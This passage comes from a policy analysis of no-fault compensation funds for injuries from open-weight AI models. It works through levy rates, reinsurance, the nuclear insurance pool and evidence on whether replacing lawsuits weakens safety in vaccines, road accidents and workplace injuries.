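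A narrow base could be American sales of products built on open-weight models. Nobody publishes a reliable total, so this example assumes $20 billion. A 1% levy would then raise $200 million, and an app maker with sales of $2 million would owe $20,000. If the base were actually $5 billion, raising the same amount would take a 4% levy, and that company would owe $80,000. If the base were $20 billion but a third of it escaped the levy, the rate on the rest would have to be 1.5%.

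The table also applies both bases to other budgets. The smallest budget is the middle estimate for a fund that covers only bodily injury, and the largest is the middle estimate for one that also covers sexual images and fraud. The last column shows the equivalent cost per American adult, based on a population of about 265 million adults.

| Annual budget | Chip sales of $57.6 billion | Product sales of $20 billion | Cost per adult |
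|---|---|---|---|
| $37 million | 0.06% | 0.2% | $0.14 |
| $200 million | 0.35% | 1.0% | $0.75 |
| $530 million | 0.92% | 2.7% | $2.00 |

None of these charges would be crippling, so the stronger objection to a levy is that the right rate is hard to set. Haykel notes that without good data on AI harms, administrators could leave the fund short of money or overcharge the industry. It would be sensible to pay for a pilot with tax money, then introduce a levy at a rate that officials review every year. Lawmakers should write off any early shortfall or repay it quickly so that interest doesn't accumulate as it did in the coal fund.

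### When losses exceed the fund

Suppose a flaw in a widely used model causes $2 billion of injuries in one year, and the fund has $200 million. Under a cap, the fund pays out only that amount and has to decide who gets it. Proportional reduction gives everyone 10% of what they are owed, so the patient who needs $2.31 million for a lifetime of care receives $231,000, enough for less than two and a half years. Paying claims in the order they are decided, as the vaccine law requires, covers some people in full and leaves the others waiting. It would be fairer to pay for urgent medical care first and reduce the other payments in proportion.

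The fund could also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers and funds. It might bear the first $200 million of losses and pay a reinsurer to cover the next $300 million. If there were a 2% chance each year that losses would use up the reinsurer's full $300 million, the average annual cost would be $6 million. A reinsurer would charge more than that, perhaps much more, because nobody knows whether the chance is 2%. Reinsurers normally protect themselves by covering unrelated risks, such as storms in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. That works badly for a popular open-weight model, since the same flaw could injure people in many countries at once.

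Nuclear power has the most developed system for such losses. Private insurers in the 1950s would cover only $60 million per plant, far less than a serious accident might cost. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, under which the government promised up to $500 million more in return for a fee. It later replaced most of that promise with a pool financed by the industry. The system now has three layers:

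- Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of roughly $25 million. With about 95 reactors, the two layers together come to around $16 billion.
- Above that, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress has undertaken to consider whatever further action is needed to compensate the public.

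If losses look likely to exceed the limit, a court must approve a plan for dividing the money, and only 15% of the total may be paid before the court approves it. This keeps the earliest claimants from exhausting the pool. The largest American payout so far was about $71 million, for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the second layer has never been used.

The pool costs operators very little until something goes wrong, which would suit an AI fund with no history of claims. But the nuclear pool works because the government licenses every reactor and can find its owner. A comparable AI pool could include the largest cloud companies and developers. If ten of them each promised up to $500 million after a disaster, the fund would have up to another $5 billion. It could not collect from an anonymous releaser, or from a foreign one with no assets to seize.

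### Charging for the risk of a disaster

Officials set the original nuclear fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount, regardless of how carefully the operator ran the plant. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this formula could have encouraged care only in choosing a plant's size at the design stage. Trout's proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program would instead base fees on estimated risk.

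Developers would have to join the scheme if they trained a model above a threshold of "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. They would pay a fee for each training run, and in return the government would cover their liability for disasters too large for any private insurer to bear. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely they were. For example, if experts saw a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model would cause a $500 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $50 million, which could be the starting point for the fee.

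The survey would include developers because they know most about their models, but they also have a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee and making sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers. Respondents would earn money under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If they predict on average that 20% will call a disaster likely, but 35% do, that answer scores ln(35/20), or about 0.56, while the opposite answer scores ln(65/80), or about −0.21. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so each expects to score best by answering truthfully, provided that most others do too.

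The method gives experts a reason to be honest, but they could still be wrong. No AI disaster on this scale has occurred, and if the experts share a mistaken assumption, the fee will also be wrong. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing and that neither a government nor a company could pay for human extinction.

The proposal would do less for victims than its name suggests. Trout recommends spending the fees on public programmes such as safety research, which would leave no dedicated reserve for compensation, so victims of a disaster would depend on general taxation. For research, the government would top up developers' contributions under a formula that favours projects with many backers. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of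 it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. This would give developers a reason to finance research that helps them all.

Renee Henson argues for state support of AI insurance in a 2025 law review article, *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. Haykel cites the article and observes that harm from AI agents can arise in many settings, whereas car accidents, vaccine injuries and oil spills are fairly well understood. That variety is a reason for a government to share the risk, since private insurers tend to refuse cover or charge high premiums when they cannot estimate their losses.

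American terrorism insurance is one model for government backing. Private insurers sell the policies and bear the first losses. After a large attack, the government pays 80% of what exceeds each insurer's deductible, up to an overall limit of $100 billion a year, and can recover some of the money through surcharges on policyholders. For AI, such backing could help the app's maker in claim C buy insurance, making the patient more likely to be paid. It would not help the woman in claim A, because whoever made the images will not have bought a policy.

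Trout's fee would also miss openly released models trained abroad, because a government can only charge for training in its territory or by companies it can reach. If a company in Hangzhou trains a model and publishes the weights, an American can download them the same day without anyone having paid the fee. Many of the most widely used open-weight models come from China, so the programme would miss a large part of the risk while making domestic releases more expensive. It would also miss small image and voice models like those behind claims A and D. To include foreign models, a government could charge the fee when a company first offers one commercially within its borders. Cloud hosts and app makers would then pay for Chinese models as they would for American ones, though people who ran the weights at home would still pay nothing.

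## What happened to safety when lawsuits were replaced

A business that no longer pays for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it, unless a regulator, its reputation or a risk-based levy gives it another. This moral hazard argument is probably the most serious objection to a no-fault fund. Researchers have tested it for vaccines, road accidents and workplace injuries, and their estimates range from a fall in deaths to a rise of about 16%.

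### What a precaution is worth

Suppose the maker of the dosing app in claim C can check every update against a standard reference. The checks cost $300,000 a year and prevent four injuries, each of which would cost a patient $100,000. They are worth making, because they prevent $400,000 of harm. A maker that cares only about money will make them if:

- cost of the precaution < share of the harm the maker pays for × injuries prevented × loss per injury

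If every injured patient would sue and win, the maker pays 100% of their losses, and the checks save it $400,000 in damages. If patients cannot sue and a tax-financed fund pays them instead, the maker pays none of their losses. It then drops the checks, and four more patients bleed each year. Their losses are $100,000 more than the maker saves.

Lawsuits can also fail to protect people. In this example, the maker runs the checks only if it expects to pay for more than three-quarters of the harm, but most injured people never sue. Hardly any of the patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals made a claim. Replacing lawsuits this rare with a fund would lose little deterrence, although a few large verdicts and their publicity can deter a company more than its average liability would.

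Liability insurance weakens the incentive as well. If the maker pays a fixed premium, its insurer pays for the four injuries even though the patients can sue, so replacing lawsuits with a fund that charges a flat levy would change the incentive very little. The maker has a financial reason to test only if its own bill, whether a court judgment, an insurance premium or a levy, rises when its app injures more people.

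### Vaccines after 1988

*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) argues that a strict regulator can make lawsuits redundant. In its model, a manufacturer facing lawsuits adds safety until another dollar spent on it would save less than a dollar in legal costs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses American vaccines, also sets a minimum level of safety. If that minimum is higher than the level lawsuits would produce, shielding the manufacturer from liability lowers prices without affecting safety. If the minimum is lower, the shield lets safety fall towards it. If a regulator required the $300,000 checks for the dosing app, they would be done regardless of who compensated the patients, but the requirement would not secure precautions the regulator had not thought of.

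Philipson and colleagues studied the US vaccine injury programme, the VICP, which opened in 1988. Before then, parents had filed many lawsuits over the pertussis (whooping cough) component of the combined DTP vaccine. The DT vaccine, which was similar but lacked that component, attracted few suits. DTP and DT had cost almost the same in 1975, at 76 and 74 cents a dose, but DTP became far more expensive once lawsuits multiplied. By 1995 the price of DTP had fallen 34% from its 1988 level, while the price of DT had risen slightly. The 34% figure excludes a new tax of $4.56 a dose, but they report similar results with the tax included. The fall in price is good evidence that lawsuits had made DTP more expensive.

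Their evidence on safety is much weaker. They assumed without testing that vaccines already on sale stayed as safe as before, because the designs had not changed. But a manufacturer could have become less careful in its factory without altering a design. For newer vaccines, Philipson and colleagues used reports to the national database of side effects from 1990 to 2006. Five vaccines introduced before the programme averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000, and eight classed as introduced afterwards averaged 9.28. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and they concluded that the newer vaccines were no less safe.

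Anyone can report a side effect to that database without proof that the vaccine caused it. The rates are also doubtful because Philipson and colleagues label them as rates per dose but divided the reports by the number of children of the recommended age. For flu vaccine, that meant every child from six months to 18 years, including the many who never received it. For the rotavirus vaccine, which they list as introduced in 2006, they counted 36 million children, or about nine years' births. Both choices make the newer vaccines look safer. Leaving those two vaccines out raises the newer group's average to 11.7, still below the older group's 15.4, but a comparison of so few vaccines could easily miss a real decline in safety. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the data are consistent with the newer vaccines attracting 40% more reports than the older ones.

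Gayle DeLong reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. DeLong compared adverse-event ratios for eight vaccines licensed before the 1986 Act took effect with those for 21 licensed afterwards, and found significantly more reported problems with the newer vaccines. These reports are also unverified. Doctors tend to report more about unfamiliar vaccines than established ones, publicity prompts parents to report, and some reports come from lawyers preparing claims. Newer vaccines are also given to different people, such as teenagers, who often faint after any injection. A change in reporting could therefore produce DeLong's result even if vaccines had become safer. A better test would compare vaccines with medicines whose manufacturers could still be sued, but neither study did that.

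In one case after the Act, regulators responded to a vaccine failure without a lawsuit. RotaShield, an earlier rotavirus vaccine, went on sale in 1998. In July 1999, after reports that some infants had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, federal officials told doctors to stop using it, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. The unverified reports provided an early warning in this case, although they are a poor measure of overall vaccine safety.

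### The argument over better designs

A regulator can withdraw a dangerous vaccine more easily than it can make a company improve an acceptable one. U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about this in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP vaccination in 1992. Her parents argued that the manufacturer should have used a safer design, and lost six to two.

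Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that lawsuits over design encourage better products and compensate the injured, but held that Congress had provided for both in other ways. The VICP pays the injured. The health secretary must promote vaccines with fewer side effects, a national programme sets research priorities, manufacturers and doctors must report adverse reactions, and the FDA can revoke a licence.

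Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that none of this obliges a company to improve a vaccine that already sells well. The FDA checks whether a vaccine is safe and effective, not whether a better one is feasible. Most routine childhood vaccines have only one or two manufacturers, so competition also gives companies little reason to improve them. She called the result a system with "only carrots and no sticks". The remaining lawsuits add little pressure, since 99.8% of successful VICP claimants accepted their awards and gave up the right to sue, according to Justice Department records cited in her dissent.

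The majority called the dissenting justice's doubts about the agencies "probably questionable, but surely beside the point", because the U.S. Supreme Court was deciding what Congress had enacted. Neither opinion included measurements of safety. The history of the DTP vaccine also doesn't settle how the liability shield affected safety. Manufacturers replaced the vaccine in the 1990s with a version that causes fewer reactions, so improvement continued under the shield. But Japan had used such vaccines since 1981, and the American lawsuits of the 1980s may have prompted some of the research.

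### Road deaths under no-fault insurance

There is more data on road accidents, because American states changed their laws at different times and road deaths are systematically recorded. By 1975, sixteen states had limited injury suits between drivers, so a driver who injured someone there was less likely to be sued. Whether this makes people drive less carefully is an open question, since drivers have reason to avoid a crash no matter who pays for it.

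Elisabeth Landes published the first influential estimate in 1982, finding that modest limits on lawsuits had raised fatal accidents by 2% to 5%, and strict limits by as much as 10% to 15%. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund then repeated the analysis with data covering a longer period and found the opposite. Paul Kochanowski and Madelyn Young found no significant effect.

Simple comparisons between states don't help in choosing among these results. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reported that injury rates per mile driven were about 23% higher in no-fault states from 1982 to 1994. But in a data set that starts in the 1970s, no-fault states had fewer deaths, about 21 per billion miles compared with 24 elsewhere. States also differ in how fast people drive, how much they drink, how many drivers are under 25 and how quickly an ambulance arrives.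 David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss adjusted for such differences and concluded in 2001 that no-fault laws increased deaths.

Most no-fault states made insurance compulsory at the same time, which further complicates the comparison. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) separates the two reforms by comparing no-fault states with states that required insurance but left drivers free to sue. Using records from 1970 to 1998, it estimates that limits on lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year if applied nationwide. Deaths also rose more where the limits were stricter, as the moral hazard argument predicts.

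That result is less secure than it appears, because the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at a four-year window around each state's change. Drivers may have changed their habits slowly, or something else may have changed in those states over the following decades.

Cohen and Dehejia also tested whether insurance itself makes people careless. They estimated that each percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers due to compulsory insurance raises traffic deaths by 2%. But the laws had no clear effect on deaths overall, which makes that estimate hard to trust. They suggest this is because people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once driving without insurance was illegal. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where the law required drivers to buy more cover.

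David Loughran of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, disagreed. He examined accident trends from 1967 to 1989 and found no evidence that no-fault laws had raised fatal accident rates in the states that adopted them. He also found no link with overall accident rates or negligent driving. But fuel shortages and a national speed limit reduced road deaths everywhere in the mid-1970s, and an effect of a few per cent would be hard to detect against such a large change. The US evidence is most consistent with a small rise in deaths or no rise.

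### Quebec and New Zealand

In 1978 Quebec went further than any American state and abolished all lawsuits over bodily injury on the road. Rose Anne Devlin estimated in 1992 that the change raised fatal accidents by nearly 10%. The province's public insurer charged drivers the same for injury cover whatever their record, which made driving cheaper for those most likely to crash. The same reform also made insurance for damage to other people's property compulsory. Devlin's figure therefore measures the effect of the whole package, and the loss of lawsuits may account for only part of the increase.

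A later change in Quebec isolates the effect of pricing much better. In 1992 the public insurer began charging more to drivers with demerit points, which drivers get for offences such as speeding. Georges Dionne and colleagues found in 2011 that this reduced traffic violations by 15%. They measured violations, not deaths. But drivers had no right to sue each other before or after the change, so the study is good evidence that a no-fault scheme can encourage care through its prices.

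New Zealand abolished suits over almost all accidental injuries in 1974. In 1989, Ian McEwin compared the country with Australia's states and territories and estimated that road deaths were about 16% higher where a no-fault scheme had entirely replaced the right to sue. Only New Zealand and Australia's thinly populated Northern Territory had done that, so anything else unusual about those two places could have distorted the result. Craig Brown examined New Zealand's accident record in 1985 and saw no sign that driving had deteriorated. Road deaths fell after 1974, but the government had also lowered the speed limit during the oil crisis.

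The size of McEwin's estimate is hard to explain. Since 1928, New Zealand had required drivers to insure against injuring others, at premiums that did not depend on their driving record. A careless driver seldom paid much even when victims could sue, so the 1974 reform removed very little financial incentive to drive safely.

New Zealand's hospitals provide evidence closer to claim C. Peter Davis and colleagues reviewed patient records and reported in 2002 that 12.9% of admissions to public hospitals involved an adverse event, meaning harm from the care itself. Similar reviews in places where patients could sue found rates of 16.6% in Australia and 10.8% in two London hospitals. Reviewers in the three countries used somewhat different definitions, so a small effect can't be detected by comparing these rates. But the rates make it unlikely that ending malpractice suits caused safety to collapse.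 Doctors in New Zealand still answer to professional bodies and, since the 1990s, to a commissioner who investigates patients' complaints.

### Deaths at work

Workers' compensation is the strongest example of a no-fault scheme that may have made people safer. In 1989, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared American workers using records of deaths by state and industry. More generous benefits were associated with fewer deaths, and they estimated that the death rate would be at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation. They attributed this to employers paying higher premiums when their workers get hurt, so that higher benefits make accidents more expensive for employers.

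Moore and Viscusi observed states with higher and lower benefits and extrapolated to a world with none, so this estimate does not directly compare compensation with lawsuits. If Congress abolished workers' compensation, injured workers would sue, which would restore some of employers' incentive to prevent injuries. James Chelius made the more relevant comparison in 1976, using the period when states first replaced negligence suits with compensation. He found that deaths from machinery accidents fell.

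In 1987, Price Fishback found the reverse in coal mining, where fatal accident rates rose when states switched to workers' compensation in the early twentieth century. Miners worked in small, scattered underground rooms, were usually paid by the ton, and saw a foreman only occasionally. A miner could earn more by digging coal instead of propping up the roof, and after the reform his family could expect compensation if the roof fell. Mine owners now paid for more accidents, but apparently found this cheaper than supervising every room. A factory owner, by contrast, could put a guard on a machine once and protect everyone who used it.

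Making a mine owner pay for accidents improves safety only where the owner can prevent them at a reasonable cost. This is a problem for any plan to charge releasers for what strangers do with their models, because a releaser has even less control over those strangers than a mine owner had over miners.

### Experience rating and its side effects

Insurers and governments can link premiums to safety through experience rating, which sets a contributor's charge by its own record of claims. They usually combine that record with the average for similar businesses:

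- charge = Z × the contributor's own past claim costs + (1 − Z) × the average for its group

Z, the "credibility" of the record, lies between 0 and 1. It is high for a large employer, whose claims follow a stable pattern, and low for a small one, whose record mostly reflects luck. A ten-worker firm with an expected rate of three injuries per 100 workers a year would have a 41% chance of no injuries in three years, and a firm of the same size that was twice as safe would have a 64% chance. An insurer therefore can't confidently tell the two apart after three years without an injury.

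If an app maker spends $300,000 on checks that prevent $400,000 of injuries, its savings depend on Z, the weight that experience rating gives to a firm's own claims. If Z is 0.8, the firm saves $320,000 in later charges, more than the checks cost. If Z is 0.1, it saves only $40,000 and has no financial reason to run them. Small businesses have a low Z, so experience rating gives them little incentive to prevent injuries. Raising Z for them would strengthen the incentive, but it would also mean charging some unlucky firms a great deal.

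Emile Tompa and colleagues reviewed the research in 2007 and found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces workplace injuries. But many of the studies count claims, a serious weakness because an employer can lower its premium by preventing either injuries or claims. It can contest whether an injury happened at work, press an injured worker to return too early, or persuade them to take ordinary sick leave.

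Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed several hundred firms in Quebec and reported in 2002 that experience rating led firms with more at stake to invest more in safety and also to put more effort into managing and disputing claims. Harry Arthurs, who reviewed the finances of Ontario's compensation board in 2012, thought claim suppression was a serious enough problem that the board should give up experience rating unless it was prepared to detect and punish the employers responsible.

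Deaths are much harder to hide. Christopher Bruce and Frank Atkins found that death rates fell after Ontario introduced experience rating in its forestry and construction industries in 1984. This suggests that some of the improvement elsewhere is real, though the study covered two dangerous industries where employers had many accidents to prevent.

### What took the lawsuit's place

Much of the disagreement among these studies becomes easier to understand when the schemes are grouped by what replaced the lawsuit.

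| Scheme | What replaced the lawsuit | Does the payer save by preventing harm? | Estimated effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccines | Product licensing and a flat tax | Little, beyond protecting its licence and sales | Conflicting and unreliable |
| US no-fault motor insurance | Private premiums that partly reflect a driver's record | Partly | Conflicting, from fewer deaths to as much as 15% more |
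| Quebec roads, 1978–1992 | A flat public premium | No | Nearly 10% more deaths |
| Quebec roads after 1992 | A public premium that rises with demerit points | Yes | 15% fewer violations |
| New Zealand roads | Flat levies | No | From no visible change to about 16% more deaths |
| Workers' compensation in general | Premiums linked to claims, at least for large employers | Yes | Fewer deaths |
| Early workers' compensation in coal mines | Employer-financed compensation | Yes, but supervision cost too much | More deaths |

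The largest estimated increase in road deaths comes from places with flat charges, and the clearest improvements come from schemes that charge more for dangerous behaviour. This fits the moral hazard argument but doesn't prove it, because Landes's highest estimate for American states is almost as large, there are only a few cases, and researchers measured them in different ways.

American no-fault insurers charge bad drivers more, so the system might look like an exception. The likely explanation is that a careless driver's insurer no longer pays for most of the injuries in the other car, so the premium reflects the driver's record but covers less of the harm they do to others. A levy on app makers would have the same weakness if it reflected only the claims that were cheapest to settle.

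Police and licensing authorities also continued to punish dangerous driving in all these places. Abolishing lawsuits removed only one of several deterrents, which may be why even the most pessimistic estimates are fairly modest. Those percentages should not be applied to AI, where the other deterrents are weaker.

### What carries over to open models

No study has measured how liability affects the care that releasers of open-weight models take, so the conclusions here are inferences from the older schemes. The vaccine evidence is the least transferable because it depends so heavily on FDA regulation. The FDA requires manufacturers to complete clinical trials before selling a vaccine and to get approval for later changes. No agency imposes the same requirements on open-weight models, so a hobbyist can modify an image model without approval. The European Union's AI Act requires developers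 of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require a licence before release.

Officials could stop the use of the RotaShield vaccine within a year of its launch because doctors followed their advice and the manufacturer controlled the supply. A regulator that discovered an equally serious fault in an open-weight model could warn people and ask hosts to remove it, but could not recall copies already downloaded. Philipson and colleagues' case for a liability shield depends on a binding minimum level of safety. Most releasers face no such minimum, so the case does not apply to them.

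It may apply to the app maker in claim C. Regulators treat much medical software as a device. The FDA reviews some devices before sale, often by asking whether a new one is substantially equivalent to one it has already cleared. But Congress has exempted some software whose recommendations a clinician can check independently. If a regulator requires and enforces proper dose testing, replacing the patient's lawsuit with a fund might do little damage. Sotomayor's objection would remain, because a maker with an approved app would have no legal reason to adopt a safer model, and in AI one could appear within months.

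Experience rating would work badly for releasers at first. The middle estimate for a fund limited to bodily injury was 250 claims a year across the United States. Spread over hundreds of models and thousands of apps, that would leave almost every contributor with a clean record, which would be weak evidence of safety. Z, the weight given to a contributor's own record, would therefore have to be close to zero, making the levy nearly flat. A few large companies that deploy models might accumulate enough claims within some years to set their own rates, but a university that publishes one model never would.

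Claims would also be hard to attribute. If the app maker's fine-tuning weakened the safeguards in a university's model, charging the university would punish the wrong party. Charging the app maker for each claim could encourage it to keep poor records, since the patient needs those records to show what the app recommended. A fund could discourage this by presuming in the patient's favour when a business has failed to keep such records.

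Quebec's demerit points suggest another approach. Speeding offences are far more common than fatal crashes, so the insurer can learn about a driver's habits before a fatal crash happens. A fund could similarly set a commercial developer's levy by how its model performs in safety tests or how quickly it corrects reported flaws. Demerit points work because speeding clearly causes crashes. Nobody has shown as firm a link between a model's test scores and the injuries it later causes, and developers could train models to do well on a known test. Even so, a levy based on regular tests chosen by outsiders would give a developer more reason to improve than a flat charge.

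How much safety would be lost under a fund also depends on how much lawsuits deter releasers now, which is probably only a little. Suppose that removing dangerous material from a model's training data would cost the releaser $1 million and prevent strangers from using the model to do $5 million of harm. If victims could recover only 1% of their losses from the releaser, because of the difficulties of proof and causation, the precaution would save the releaser $50,000 in damages. A releaser that spends the $1 million today does so for its reputation, its principles or fear of regulation, and a fund would not remove those reasons.

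The 1% figure is invented, and the true one could be higher. A large company may react to even a tiny chance of an enormous verdict. American courts have barely begun to decide such cases, so a liability shield adopted now could also remove deterrence that would otherwise develop. A shield for non-commercial releasers in Europe would remove much less deterrence, because the new product liability rules already exempt them. Compensating the person at home who followed a university model's bad advice would leave the university's incentives almost unchanged.

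The app maker, by contrast, has customers, keeps records and can test its product before selling it, and injured patients have a realistic chance of winning in court. A fund is easiest to justify and run for bodily injury, but for commercial products that is also where replacing lawsuits would probably damage safety most.

Timing limits how much any levy can improve the safety of open releases. A driver who pays more after an offence can slow down the next day, and a factory owner can repair a machine after the first injury. A releaser whose charge rises because of last year's claims can make its next model safer, but the model that caused those claims will stay in circulation. An incentive to make a model's weights safer has to reach the releaser before publication, when there are no claims to base it on.

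## Choosing which lawsuits remain and what releasers must do

The prospect of a lawsuit and the promise of legal protection for taking certain precautions can both influence a releaser before it publishes a model's weights. A legislature that creates a fund therefore has to decide how much to limit the right to sue, and what to require of releasers in return for any limits.

Existing schemes offer four arrangements. Claims B and C show how the arrangements differ, because the firm whose records an intruder destroyed has nobody to sue, while the patient who received the wrong dose has several possible defendants. The comparison assumes that the firm spent $60,000 restoring its records. It also assumes that the patient lost $80,000 in medical bills and wages, which the fund would pay, and that a court would add $70,000 for pain. The fund is assumed to have wide cover, since a narrow one would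 pay the firm nothing under any arrangement.

### The fund replaces lawsuits

New Zealand's scheme works this way for physical injuries. The patient would receive $80,000 and could not sue the app's maker, the clinic or the releaser. The firm would receive $60,000 and give up a suit against the releaser that it would probably have lost. Nobody would spend money arguing about fault, so this is likely to be the cheapest arrangement to run.

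The app's maker gains most from the protection against lawsuits. If its app injured 20 patients who could each have won $150,000, the fund would save the maker $3 million and weaken its incentive to test the next version. Lawmakers would also have to deny the protection to deliberate wrongdoers. Otherwise the firm in claim B couldn't sue the intruder even if the police found them.

### The claimant chooses

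Under the second arrangement, a claimant who accepts an award gives up the right to sue. The main US vaccine programme, the VICP, lets people see the judgment before they decide whether to accept, but the fund for victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 required applicants to give up most lawsuits when they applied, before they knew what they would get.

If the patient won in court, a lawyer would typically take a third of the $150,000, leaving the patient $100,000. A patient who cared only about the average outcome would take the fund's $80,000 unless the chance of winning was above 80%. Most people would probably take the fund's money even with a somewhat better chance of winning, because a lawsuit takes years and can end with nothing. If the fund offered only $40,000, the threshold would fall to 40% and many more patients would sue. A smaller award therefore leaves the app's maker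 facing more liability.

This arrangement sends the strongest cases to court, which preserves some deterrence against the worst conduct. The choice does not help the firm, because it has no lawsuit to choose.

### The fund pays first and then sues

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is the best-known example of the third arrangement. Congress authorised its use in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and has financed it largely with a tax on each barrel of oil. A fisherman whose nets are ruined by a spill first claims compensation from the ship's owner. If the owner refuses, or hasn't settled within 90 days, the fisherman can claim from the fund, which pays and takes over the right to collect from the owner. The fund also pays for "mystery spills", whose source nobody can identify.

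An AI fund could skip the 90-day step for injured people. It would pay the patient $80,000 and then sue the app's maker to recover the money, while the patient could still sue for pain. It would pay the firm $60,000 and hold a claim against the intruder, but that claim would be worthless unless the police made an arrest.

Recovery actions could put more pressure on a careless maker than patients do alone. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an app injures 100 people. Without a fund, perhaps five sue and three win, so the maker pays $450,000. With a fund, 40 might apply, costing the fund $3.2 million. The fund could bring one action for all 40, using the same experts and test results, and if it recovered three-quarters of its money, the maker would pay $2.4 million. The reasoning depends only on more people applying to a fund than going to court, which seems very likely.

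The fund would have to prove a defect or carelessness, so it would need lawyers and a proper finding on causation in each claim. It might also neglect these lawsuits, since officials get little credit for one that takes six years. The oil fund benefits from a rule that larger ships must have a certificate showing that their owners can pay for a spill, and an AI fund would lack that advantage. A government could require the makers of medical apps to carry insurance, but it could hardly require the same of everyone who uploads a model.

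### The fund pays only as a last resort

Funds for victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers usually follow the fourth arrangement. Germany's fund collects from motor insurers in proportion to the number and type of vehicles they cover, and pays when there is no insurer to do so. Under this model, the firm could apply immediately, but the patient would have to claim against the app's maker first and could apply to the fund only if the maker was bankrupt or untraceable.

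A fund that pays only when nobody else will is by far the cheapest option for the public, but the patient could spend years proving that nobody else will pay. Under European motor law, the compensation body can't require victims to prove that the driver can't or won't pay. An AI fund should have the same rule.

The law would also have to define "no defendant". The person at home who followed a university model's bad advice can find the university, which may be rich, but European product liability law exempts it. The international fund for oil spills from tankers has wording that would cover this case. It pays when the shipowner cannot, when the damage exceeds the owner's liability limit, and when the owner isn't liable.

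A firm whose records were deleted by an unknown intruder's AI agent might recover less from a fund than it expects. European countries may refuse to pay for property damage by an unidentified vehicle unless the accident also caused significant injuries, partly because anyone could blame a dented door on a driver who sped away. A business could just as easily delete its own records and blame an unknown intruder's agent.

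| Arrangement | Firm in claim B | Patient in claim C, solvent app maker | Patient in claim C, bankrupt app maker | When a solvent maker pays for its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund replaces lawsuits | $60,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | Only through a levy |
| Claimant chooses | $60,000 | $80,000, or a chance of $100,000 after legal fees | $80,000 | When a patient refuses the award and wins |
| Fund pays, then sues | $60,000 | $80,000, plus anything the patient wins for pain | $80,000 | When the fund or a patient proves liability |
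| Last resort | $60,000, unless the fund excludes property losses | A chance of $100,000 after legal fees | $80,000 | When a patient wins |

The choice hardly affects the firm. For the patient, the third arrangement looks best because it provides compensation quickly and makes the maker pay when the maker deserves to. A government with little money could reasonably start with the fourth.

### Where the AI proposals fit

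In 2019, Jin Yoshikawa proposed universal no-fault social insurance for personal injuries as a way to share the costs of AI. This proposal comes closest to New Zealand's scheme. If it covered injuries regardless of cause, the patient would not have to show that the app ran on an open-weight model, or even that AI was involved. The firm would get nothing, because it suffered no personal injury.

A second proposal would let claimants choose between an award from a fund and a lawsuit. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) starts from the legal principle that people are generally liable only for harm they could have foreseen. Some AI systems behave in ways nobody could foresee, so a victim's lawsuit may fail even when the cause is clear. The paper recommends guarantee schemes like those that protect bank deposits. The AI industry would pay in advance,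 at rates that reflect risk, and a separate agency would run each sector's scheme. Anyone who accepted an award would waive the right to sue.

The patient would qualify if the app's error was unforeseeable, or if a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. The firm fits less well, because criminals' use of AI to break into networks is foreseeable and the firm's difficulty is that it can't find the intruder. Erdélyi and Erdélyi decline to recommend limits on cover. They also give no rule for deciding which member of "the AI industry" should contribute for a model that a volunteer gives away.

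A 2024 European design would combine a fund with a possible recovery action. The fund would pay for physical and psychological injury from systems that the European Union's AI Act defines as "high-risk", without requiring claimants to prove a defect. Tort law would still govern property damage and financial loss, so the firm would not qualify. The patient probably would, because regulators normally treat a dosing app as a medical device, and a device that needs an outside safety assessment counts as high-risk.

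This design deals with free and foreign AI better than the others. The "providers" of high-risk systems pay into the fund, and the AI Act's definition of that term includes those who supply a system free of charge. If the provider is outside the EU, a distributor pays instead. But the design covers only finished systems with a risky purpose. This excludes a general-purpose model on a home computer, so the person who asked it about a dose would again be left out. The proposal also leaves the fund's effect on safety to later research.

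In a regulatory sandbox, companies test new products under official supervision with some rules relaxed. Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?*, points out that existing sandboxes generally leave the company liable for any harm to outsiders, and that Utah's expressly excludes state liability. Tran argues that a government that designs and supervises an experiment shares responsibility for the risk, and should therefore run a no-fault scheme alongside strict liability, for harm during the test and harm from systems the sandbox has approved.

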